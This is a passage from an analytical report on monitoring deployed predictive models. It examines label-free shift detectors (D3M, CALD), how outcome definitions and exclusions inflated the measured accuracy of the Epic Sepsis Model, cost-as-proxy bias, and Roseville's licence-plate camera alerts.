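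Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this into a monitor called D3M. They train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of possible scores for each case, and sampling from that range gives many slightly different sets of predictions. For each of many batches of held-out data from the original conditions, D3M finds the sampled set that disagrees most with the network's usual predictions and stores its disagreement rate. These rates show how much disagreement is normal. In use, D3M does the same with each live batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high. For example, if 90% of the original batches had a maximum disagreement below 12%, a live batch with 20% would set off an alarm. D3M needs neither labels nor the original training data at this stage, which is convenient if that data consists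 of medical records.

D3M was tested on three public datasets where models are known to perform worse. In the heart-disease data, the patients come from different hospitals. CIFAR-10.1 is a later attempt to recreate a well-known set of small photographs, and Camelyon17 contains tissue slides that hospitals stained and scanned differently. The table shows how often each method detected the problem from a batch of 50 unlabelled cases, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%.

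| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier trained to tell old data from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD-D, a two-sample test | 27% | 5% | 69% |

The disagreement methods did well on all three datasets, while the other two methods in the table nearly always missed the change in the photographs. D3M was somewhat weaker than Detectron on two of the datasets, and its heart-disease results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

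A fourth dataset, from hospital internal-medicine wards, tested whether D3M would avoid false alarms. A model trained on patients admitted before 2018 to predict death within 14 days lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was used on increasing numbers of patients from other age groups, its accuracy clearly fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the change.

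The mathematical guarantee covers only yes-or-no predictions and an idealised D3M that can search through every plausible model. It also requires the correct label for any given input to stay the same after deployment, which rules out concept shift. The guarantee can fail if the deployed model was already poor, because plausible models may then disagree with it more on the old data than on the new. In that case, the chance of detecting a harmful shift is about as low as the false-alarm rate, however much data the monitor gets.

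The argument linking disagreement to accuracy also has a gap. Nguyen and colleagues show that if accuracy falls while the correct labels stay the same, some plausible model must disagree more with the deployed one. To show the reverse, that more disagreement means lower accuracy, they assume that no set of inputs changes in probability by more than κ, and that disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small allowance for error. But the inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement can't rise by more than κ, and the two conditions can't both hold if there is any shift at all. The proof therefore doesn't establish the reverse, and a harmless shift may still cause an alarm.

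*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), a successor from some of the same researchers, suggests that this does happen. It presents CALD, a monitor for models that make predictions from a table of labelled examples without being retrained for each task. CALD briefly adjusts the last part of the model to stay correct on some familiar labelled cases while contradicting its own earlier predictions on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the familiar cases, these aims conflict and the model does worse on the familiar cases. The aims hardly interfere with each other when the batch is very different, so CALD treats an unusually good result on the familiar cases as the alarm signal.

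CALD was tested on 14 datasets, seven with harmful shifts, where accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven with harmless ones. With TabICL, one of the two models used, CALD detected six of the harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and the seventh 71% of the time. It raised no alarm at least 76% of the time on four of the harmless shifts, but less than half the time on the other three. On one of those three, a dataset of diabetes patients' records, it raised an alarm every time even though the model's accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. The alternatives were mostly worse. One two-sample test raised an alarm every time on five of the seven harmless shifts.

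Nguyen and colleagues explain that no monitor of this type can be perfect, because it responds to any shift in the inputs, while accuracy changes only if more or fewer cases fall where the model makes mistakes. Their theorem applies only to very large shifts, and its condition didn't hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they checked it. They also say that CALD doesn't cover concept shift, pure label shift or engineering errors.

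Disagreement also works better for some kinds of model than for others. Sá Neves and colleagues found that it gave a reasonable signal with small neural networks but did poorly with decision trees that learn from a continuous stream of data. They attribute the poor result to how these trees learn. The trees grow new branches but barely revise old ones, so adding conflicting data doesn't reveal much.

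### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Some shifts are obvious without a monitor. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the hospital-software supplier Epic, alerts staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

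In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the data matched the nurses' account. They compared sepsis model alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
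| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the rise in the share of patients who set off alerts. If all the missing patients had been people who never set off alerts, and nothing else had changed, that share would have risen to about 14%. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts, which staff had to deal with whatever the cause.

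The choice of measure also affected how soon a monitor could have detected the change. One week after the first case, the number of alerts was still well within the normal range, at 911 a day, because the number of patients was already falling. But the share of patients with an alert had risen to 11%. By the second week, both measures were clearly up.

A monitor on the alert rate would have caught this shift, which nurses also noticed, but neither source shows whether the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues didn't evaluate accuracy, and more alerts may be appropriate when patients are sicker. They add that even correct alerts might have led to the wrong response, since many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. The alert rate can't reveal that kind of mismatch between a model and the procedures that follow its alerts.

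### Misfit from the first day

All three definitions of shift take *X* and *Y* as given, although the supplier chose both. A monitor can detect that the values in a field have changed, but it cannot check whether the field means what the supplier thought it meant.

Leest and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true value of an input, *X*, from the value in the database, *X\**. They use the distinction for faults in data-processing software, but it applies equally well to the invoice tool, where *X* is whether the whole order has arrived and *X\** is the "received" entry. These values agreed for the supplier's earlier customers, but they differ for 8% of the manufacturing firm's invoices because its staff make the entry early. This is a concept shift relative to the supplier's training data, because the same entry now goes with a different chance that part of the order is missing. But there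 was no shift within the firm's own data, because its warehouse was already making entries early before the firm started using the tool.

Suppose the firm installs a monitor together with the tool and uses the first three months as the reference window. Those months contain 15,000 invoices, including 1,200 for part-deliveries. The fourth month has 5,000 invoices, including 400 for part-deliveries. Amounts, dates and reversal rates are distributed as before, so the monitor correctly reports no shift, apart from the occasional chance alarm, while the firm goes on overpaying.

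In the fifth month, the warehouse manager tells staff to wait for the whole order before making the entry, and the overpayments stop. Suppose the first pallet always arrives within ten days of the order and the rest always takes longer. The share of orders with a "received" entry within ten days then falls from 100% to 92%. With these window sizes, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold is about 0.02, so the drop of 0.08 sets off an alarm. This first real alarm comes when the problem ends, and an engineer who trusts the reference window may well conclude that the new entries are wrong.

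If the warehouse had adopted its habit after the reference window, the "received" entries for part-deliveries would have started to appear earlier than before, and the same test would have detected the change at about the time the overpayments began.

Papers on monitoring usually state the assumption that fails here. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) assumes that the reference data comes from conditions in which the model "is known to perform satisfactorily". Leest and colleagues likewise define the reference as held-out test data or an earlier period "with acceptable performance". The firm's first three months would qualify as reference data only if someone had compared a sample of paid invoices with the delivery notes, and that comparison would have exposed the problem without a monitor.

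The firm could instead use the supplier's data from earlier customers as the reference. The monitor might then detect the unusually early "received" entries. But the firm buys different goods, from different sellers and in different quantities, than those customers did, so many other tests would raise alarms on the first day, mostly for harmless reasons. The easiest way to stop those alarms would be to switch back to a reference window from the firm's own data, which would bring back the original problem.

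Checking for disagreement between models wouldn't help much either. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that two models trained on the same biased data can agree and both be wrong. Every model trained on the supplier's earlier customers' data would therefore approve the invoice for the missing pallet.

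## How the definition of the outcome decides what counts as a miss

The jump in alerts in early 2020 couldn't show whether the Epic Sepsis Model had become less accurate, because measuring accuracy requires a list of the patients who really had sepsis. Hospitals don't have one ready. While the illness is developing, "it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not", as Karandeep Singh of Michigan Medicine says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

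Evaluators write a rule for identifying sepsis cases from patient records afterwards. They have to decide which patients count as septic, when the sepsis began, whether to score whole hospital stays or single predictions, and which patients to leave out. Each decision can cause a missed patient to be counted as a correct result or not counted at all.

Researchers have studied this model closely because many hospitals use it. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 731 hospitals used version 2 and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1. Both versions give each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes and alert staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

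### Epic's original definition

For version 1, Epic counted patients as sepsis cases if the hospital had billed for sepsis. It dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In Singh's words, Epic built the model "to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians". If nobody noticed or billed for a patient's sepsis, that patient wasn't a case, so a low score counted as correct.

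*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, using a definition of sepsis closer to those of US federal agencies. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Singh, who worked on the study, didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. The two teams had defined sepsis and its onset differently.

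### Scores that follow the doctor's orders

Evaluators usually credit a sepsis model with an early warning if its score rises before the patient meets the formal criteria, but doctors often act before that point too. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders go into the record, and antibiotics are one of version 1's inputs, so the 10:20 score rises above the alert threshold. At 10:55, laboratory results complete the formal criteria. Measured against those criteria, the model gave 35 minutes' warning, even though the doctor had acted 20 minutes before the alert.

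Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain a clue to the answer. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much version 1 depends on it. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each hospitalisation, they took the highest score before each of three cut-off times and compared the results, using an alert threshold of 6.

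| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient had met the criteria, when an alert is no use as a warning. In the last row, a sign of treatment is an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Before those orders, the model ranked patients slightly worse than guessing would.

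The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 may be partly due to having less data earlier in a stay, not just to leakage. Patients had a median of 22 clinical orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that excludes clinicians' orders and uses only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If having less data lowers both models' AUROC equally, it explains about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, and leakage would explain the other 0.06.

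The AUROC also varied with the type of order. It was 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the blood culture, and 0.61 when they counted only those from before intravenous fluids. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

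A hospital could have found this out itself from the order times in its records, so the blindness was incidental in Bajaj's terms. But the hospital would never have found it from a dashboard that counts alerts before the formal onset.

The length of the prediction window also affects what counts as a miss. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 in two Texas emergency departments, where 5,433 of 145,885 patient visits involved sepsis. The model raised an alert at some point in 2,253 of the sepsis visits, a sensitivity of 41%. Sepsis followed within six hours of the alert, the window Epic recommends, in only 550 of them. The paper reports a sensitivity of 14.7% for that window, but it counts the other 1,703 flagged sepsis cases as "not sepsis", which leaves 3,730 cases in the denominator. With all 5,433 cases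 in the denominator, the sensitivity is 10%.

Even a warning before the formal onset may come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) asked 153 clinicians to read descriptions of real sepsis cases and say when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3, a widely used definition. A model that predicted this onset perfectly but only an hour ahead would be about six hours late by the clinicians' standard. The study used only eight cases, though, and sepsis may be easier to recognise in a written summary than on a busy ward.

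### Three definitions in the same hospitals

Version 2 uses Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested how much the definition affects the results. They ran version 2 at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians, and applied three definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits).

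Sepsis-3, common in research, requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, requires organ dysfunction and at least two general signs of inflammation, such as a fast heart rate. The Adult Sepsis Event, a public-health definition, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction at about the same time. The last two columns of the table are based on an alert threshold that balances misses against false alarms.

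| Definition | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Even if every SEP-1 case is also a Sepsis-3 case, at least 3,466 encounters count as sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1. If the model doesn't flag one of these encounters, that is a miss under Sepsis-3 and a true negative under SEP-1. If it does flag one, the alert is correct under Sepsis-3 and a false alarm under SEP-1.

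The definition under which the model scores best also depends on the measure. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC and Sepsis-3 the highest positive predictive value, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either result. A hospital that bought the model to improve its official quality scores would care most about SEP-1, but Dutta and colleagues trained their copy on Sepsis-3, following Epic's design.

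Some patients with sepsis go uncounted under more than one of these definitions. Wong and colleagues applied Sepsis-3 so that an infection counted as suspected only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. They acknowledge that their study therefore leaves out any sepsis that staff never treated. If the staff and the model both miss a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as a true negative, even though this is arguably the worst failure of all. Changing the cut-off for early warnings wouldn't add these patients to the count, but a doctor reading their charts might recognise the sepsis.

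### Per patient or per prediction

Suppose a patient spends ten days in hospital. The model raises alerts on days two, four and six, and each time a nurse checks and finds nothing. On day nine it raises another alert, and three hours later the patient develops sepsis. An evaluator who scores whole stays records one septic patient and one timely alert, and omits the three false alarms that the nurse had to check.

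Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two approaches on 31,951 hospitalisations in a three-hospital system near Boston. For the per-patient analysis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score in the whole stay. For the per-prediction analysis, they started two hours after admission and, every hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight.

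The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means the number of false alerts for every true one rose from about six to 24.

Tuttle and colleagues explain that the per-patient method discards the early false alarms of patients who later develop sepsis, such as the three in the example. The method also benefits because patients without sepsis had less time to set off a false alarm. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Finally, the method uses the time sepsis began to choose which score to evaluate, and nobody at the bedside knows that time.

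However, the gap between 0.86 and 0.62 probably overstates the effect of changing the unit. The two analyses cover slightly different cases, because the hourly one starts two hours after admission and leaves out sepsis that began earlier. It also compares only patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time, so giving higher scores at the times when sepsis is most likely doesn't improve the model's result. Other studies of version 2 found smaller differences when they scored each prediction. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.84, and at Wong and colleagues' four sites the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.07. Those studies used versions trained or tuned on local data, but Tuttle and colleagues did not.

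The increase in false alarms is more consistent. At Wong and colleagues' sites, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26% per stay, but 3% to 5% per prediction with a 12-hour window. Staff would need to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

Taking the highest score of each stay can also make a model look worse. In Kamran and colleagues' data, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours. When the researchers cut off the scores at onset, a typical patient without sepsis had many more scores than one with sepsis, and therefore more chances of a high one. This may have lowered the AUROC, which was 0.62.

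Neither unit accounts for what hospitals do with repeated alerts. Many let staff mute them for a few hours, and Wong and colleagues recommend silencing strategies to reduce the workload. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC per prediction dropped to 0.53. Patients who develop sepsis often have false alarms first, and muting after one can suppress the later, correct alert. A supplier that tests only the scores won't find this problem, because it comes from a setting the hospital chooses.

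### Sepsis in the first hour

Wong and colleagues studied version 2 independently of Epic, using 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They did follow Epic's recommendation to discard scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because Epic had found that these scores vary a lot. This left no scores for patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count, so the researchers excluded those patients.

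This removed between 9.8% (Emory) and 30.1% (Michigan) of sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues report both figures and warn hospitals about the limitation, but the headline sensitivity covers only the remaining patients. That sensitivity is 60% at every site because the researchers set each site's threshold to produce it, which lets them compare false alarms across sites.

At Michigan, 1,345 sepsis cases remained, and the model flagged 60% of them, or 807. The exclusion had removed about 580 others, none of whom had a usable score before onset. The share of all sepsis cases that the model flagged in time was therefore

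0.60 × (1 − 0.301) = 0.60 × 0.699 ≈ 0.42.

The number of septic patients without a timely alert rises from 538 to almost 1,120. The table gives the same calculation for each site.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity among counted cases | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity among all these cases | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

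These lower figures may still be slightly too high, because the study also left out patients who became septic before the model had produced any score.

One reply is that an alert wouldn't have helped these patients, because someone who meets the criteria within an hour of arrival may be so obviously ill that staff start treatment at once. According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said in 2021 that the model is meant to find patients who are harder to recognise. By that standard, the first-hour cases are outside the model's purpose, and 60% is the fairer figure.

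This is plausible for many of them, but the study doesn't report how quickly staff treated the excluded patients. A missing blood count could suggest the opposite, since staff who suspected sepsis would probably send blood to the laboratory straight away. It could also mean that the laboratory was slow. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals differ in how reliably they can get a blood count within an hour, depending on workflow, patient numbers and laboratory access.

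Which patients are excluded therefore depends partly on the hospital's own process. If a laboratory gets slower, more septic patients go without a usable score, but they are also dropped from the denominator, so the reported sensitivity may not change. The standard evaluation hides this workflow misfit. Michigan could find out how serious it is by checking when staff first gave antibiotics to the roughly 580 excluded patients.

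Including easy cases can inflate a model's measured performance as much as excluding hard ones. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and very few of these patients had sepsis. AUROC measures how often a model scores a patient with sepsis above one without it, which is easy when the other patient has a sprained ankle. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. For the Adult Sepsis Event, it fell from 0.85 to 0.69. A hospital that wants to use the model on its wards should look at the figures for admitted patients.

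### What improved in version 2

Despite these problems, version 2 clearly did better than version 1, which Wong and colleagues ran in the background on the same patients. Version 2 was better at every site and threshold. Its AUROC per stay was 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, and its positive predictive value was roughly twice as high.

Label leakage also seems to be much less of a problem. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the septic patients it flagged, the model was a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians.

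Dutta and colleagues found much the same for cultures and intravenous antibiotics. Counting only scores from before those orders made no difference to the AUROC for Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event, and lowered it slightly for SEP-1. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although they write in the paper's discussion that there was no significant degradation under any definition.

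Some of that fall may have another cause. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value across thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time, and it tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients compared. Patients who have a lactate test are sicker than average, so if the restricted analysis included mainly those patients, ranking them would be harder with or without leakage. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off earlier only for patients with such an order, the drop for lactate was at most 0.02.

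Wong and colleagues' study has a different weakness, because the alerts were live. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient qualify as a Sepsis-3 case, so the alert is counted as correct. They checked for this and found that sepsis rates hadn't changed since the switch to version 2. But version 1 had already been raising alerts at all four sites, so the check can't rule out an effect that both versions share. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores.

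Performance still varies by site. Version 2 did better at the two health systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the two specialist centres with more complex patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that Version 1 also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

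### Epic's response to the criticism

Epic disputed the 2021 Michigan study, saying that its set-up was hypothetical and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic told Jercich that the study's threshold of 6 was low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher one. This is a fair point about false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed more septic patients than the 67% missed at 6. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on it.

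The company also said that the model would probably have found 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The 2021 study uses the same 183 patients as evidence against the model. They are the septic patients flagged by the model who hadn't received timely antibiotics, 7% of the 2,552 cases. Whether 183 is a lot depends on how many alerts it takes to find them, and the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays.

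After Kamran and colleagues' study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published good results with the same model, including 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis, and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner without an increase in their use. Outcomes like these matter more than AUROC, and they could improve even if the model only flags patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. An alert might, for example, prompt a nurse who didn't know about the doctor's suspicion. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model didn't speed up antibiotics.

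The 44% comes from a comparison of patients before and after one hospital system introduced the alerts. Dutta and colleagues consider this comparison at high risk of bias, partly because it used billing codes to identify sepsis. A campaign against sepsis makes staff more aware of it, so they may record milder cases that they used to overlook. Suppose a hospital bills for 500 patients with sepsis, 100 of whom die. After the campaign, it also bills for 350 milder cases, five of whom die. The odds of death fall from 100:400 to 105:745, or by 44%, although every patient has the same outcome as before. The number of billed cases would have to rise by 70% for the added mild cases to explain the whole effect, so they may well explain only part of it.

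### Sepsis that never reaches the billing codes

Hospitals leave many sepsis cases out of their codes. Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, had physicians review 10,334 patient charts from ten German hospitals without access to the billing data. They found 1,310 cases of severe sepsis. After adjusting for how they sampled the charts, they estimated that the hospitals had coded only 30.7% of such cases correctly.

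Most of the loss happened in two steps. Clinicians had written the word "sepsis" in the chart in only about half the cases. Coders then recorded severe sepsis in 56.2% of the cases with the word and 5.5% of those without it. Patients with more organ failures were more likely to get the code, and those whose sepsis came from pneumonia were less likely to. The coded cases are therefore an incomplete and skewed sample of sepsis cases.

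Suppose there are 1,000 real cases and the hospital codes 307 of them. A model flags 80% of the coded cases, which tend to be severe, and 20% of the others. A test against the codes gives a sensitivity of 80%, but the model has found only about 385 of the 1,000 patients. The test also counts about 139 of its correct alerts as false alarms. A better model that finds more of the uncoded cases may have a lower positive predictive value on this test, and the supplier may reject it.

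These records date from 2015 to 2017, and German billing rules differ from American ones, so the 30.7% shouldn't be applied to Epic's training data. But the error is likely to be in the same direction wherever a hospital codes sepsis only when someone has named it.

### Cost as a stand-in for health

A proxy outcome can mislead even when the hospital records it perfectly. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex medical needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted healthcare costs rather than illness. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients.

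As a simple model, let

cost = access × need,

where need is the cost of all the care a patient ought to have, and access is the share of it that they get. Suppose the algorithm predicts a cost of $9,000 for each of two patients. The first has full access, so this patient's need is also $9,000. The second gets only three quarters of the necessary care, so this patient's need is $12,000. At the end of the year, each has cost exactly $9,000. Both predictions were perfect, but the second patient is a third sicker by this measure.

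Tests against cost can't reveal the problem because the algorithm predicts cost accurately. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so even an evaluator who checked the errors separately by race would have found nothing wrong. More training data would only have made the cost predictions more precise.

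Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing the scores with signs that patients' illnesses were out of control. The disparity was hidden only from people who looked at cost alone.

In the example, if the programme accepts patients with a predicted value above $10,000, it turns both patients away. If the supplier changes the label from cost to need, the algorithm predicts $12,000 for the second patient, who gets a place even with the same inputs and threshold. In the real case, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimates the size of the disparity and is not the result of retraining the algorithm with a new label. They also tested other labels. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a more direct measure of medical need made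 the selection more accurate and fairer.

The study covers one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. Obermeyer and colleagues believe the problem is widespread. In a later guide, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), they say that algorithms with the wrong target are "far more common" than those with the right target that miss it for some groups. They base this on the algorithms they have worked with, which may not be a representative sample.

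Cost may be the right target for an insurer that runs such a programme purely to reduce its spending, and the algorithm did predict which patients would be expensive. But health systems bought it to find patients with complex health needs, so for them it failed each time a healthier patient got a place instead of a sicker one.

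## Which cases are counted and which disappear

A better definition of the outcome helps only with the cases that somebody counts. The sepsis studies left some patients out of the denominator, but they reported how many. In everyday use, more cases usually go uncounted, because it's rarely anyone's job to look at the ones a tool has passed over.

### Reviewing only what the tool flags

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 have a real problem. It flags 200 cases, and 60 of those have a real problem. Staff review the 200 and find that 30% of the flags are right, which is the tool's positive predictive value. They learn nothing about the other 40 problems, which are among the 9,800 cases nobody opened. The tool's sensitivity, the share of real problems it flags, is 60%. If there had been 1,000 real problems and the tool had still caught only those 60, its sensitivity would be 6%,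 and the review would give the same result.

The share of flags that are correct can also rise as the tool gets worse. If an update leaves the tool flagging only 100 cases, 40 of them real, that share rises to 40% while the number of missed problems goes from 40 to 60. Staff could detect the missed problems by checking a random sample of unflagged cases, although before the update they would have had to open about 245 of them to find one.

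Such a sample made a large difference in a test of a Google model for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared the model with the staff who grade eye photographs for Thailand's national screening programme. A panel of specialists settled disagreements, but when the model and the local grader both found nothing serious enough to refer, the researchers mostly accepted that verdict without a check. By this measure, the model's sensitivity was 97%. The panel then checked a random 5% of the images on which the two had agreed. When the researchers extrapolated from those to the rest, the model's estimated sensitivity fell to 86%, which means it missed about four times as many cases as the main analysis suggested. The local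 graders' sensitivity also fell, from 73% to 61%, and remained well below the model's.

### Licence-plate alerts in Roseville

Police in Roseville, California, reviewed the cases their license plate cameras had flagged, and much of the coverage treated the result as a measure of the cameras' overall accuracy. The cameras come from Flock Safety, whose software reads the plates of passing vehicles and sends an alert if one matches a "hotlist" of vehicles linked to crimes. Flock claims 96% accuracy under optimal conditions, according to Forrester's *Rules Of The Road*. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) says in its headline that the cameras erred "71% of the time". Forrester treats the gap between the two figures as a measure of how much worse the cameras did in real use.

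The 71% is the share of alerts that were misreads. The Roseville Police Department says that of 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles, 1,011 were misreads and 416 were correct matches. The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to Carscoops (2026). The department doesn't say how many plates the cameras read in total, so nobody can calculate how often the cameras were wrong.

It is also unclear what the 96% measures. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by the public relations firm Red Banyan, says it is the share of individual characters that the software reads correctly. At that rate, if errors are independent, the software would read a whole seven-character plate correctly about 75% of the time (0.96⁷). The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal group that has sued cities over plate readers, quotes a different claim from the company, that its cameras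 accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates.

All three rates are compatible with Roseville's result. Suppose ten million vehicles pass the cameras and 300 of them are wanted. The last column shows how often a misread plate would have to match a plate on the hotlist for 71% of alerts to be wrong.

| Whole plates read correctly | Correct alerts | Wanted vehicles missed | Misread plates | False alerts | Misread plates that match the hotlist |
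|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 288 | 12 | 400,000 | 700 | 1 in 570 |
| 93% | 279 | 21 | 700,000 | 678 | 1 in 1,030 |
| 75% | 225 | 75 | 2,500,000 | 547 | 1 in 4,570 |

Wanted vehicles are so rare that false alerts outnumber correct ones even when only a tiny fraction of misreadings match a plate on the hotlist. The match rates in the table are only illustrative, but a hotlist can include many vehicles that never come near Roseville, while ordinary cars with similar plates drive past every day. One car can also cause several false alerts. TechSpot reports that the cameras read the 9 on one driver's plate as an 8 at least six times.

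The 71% neither refutes nor supports the 96%, because the alerts look much the same in all three rows. Flock's explanation is that Roseville's set-up is unusual. According to Red Banyan's summary of the company's position, the hardware is older, and the cameras sit higher and farther from the road than Flock recommends and capture only the rear of each car. Roseville chose the rear view to avoid recording drivers' faces. If Flock is right, its accuracy claim may hold for the installation it had in mind but not for Roseville's.

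The review doesn't include wanted vehicles that the cameras missed. Carscoops lists missed vehicles among the causes of the 71%, which can't be right, because a missed vehicle doesn't set off an alert. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* mentions them separately, as wanted vehicles that the system failed to scan and report. Police could only have learned about those vehicles from another source.

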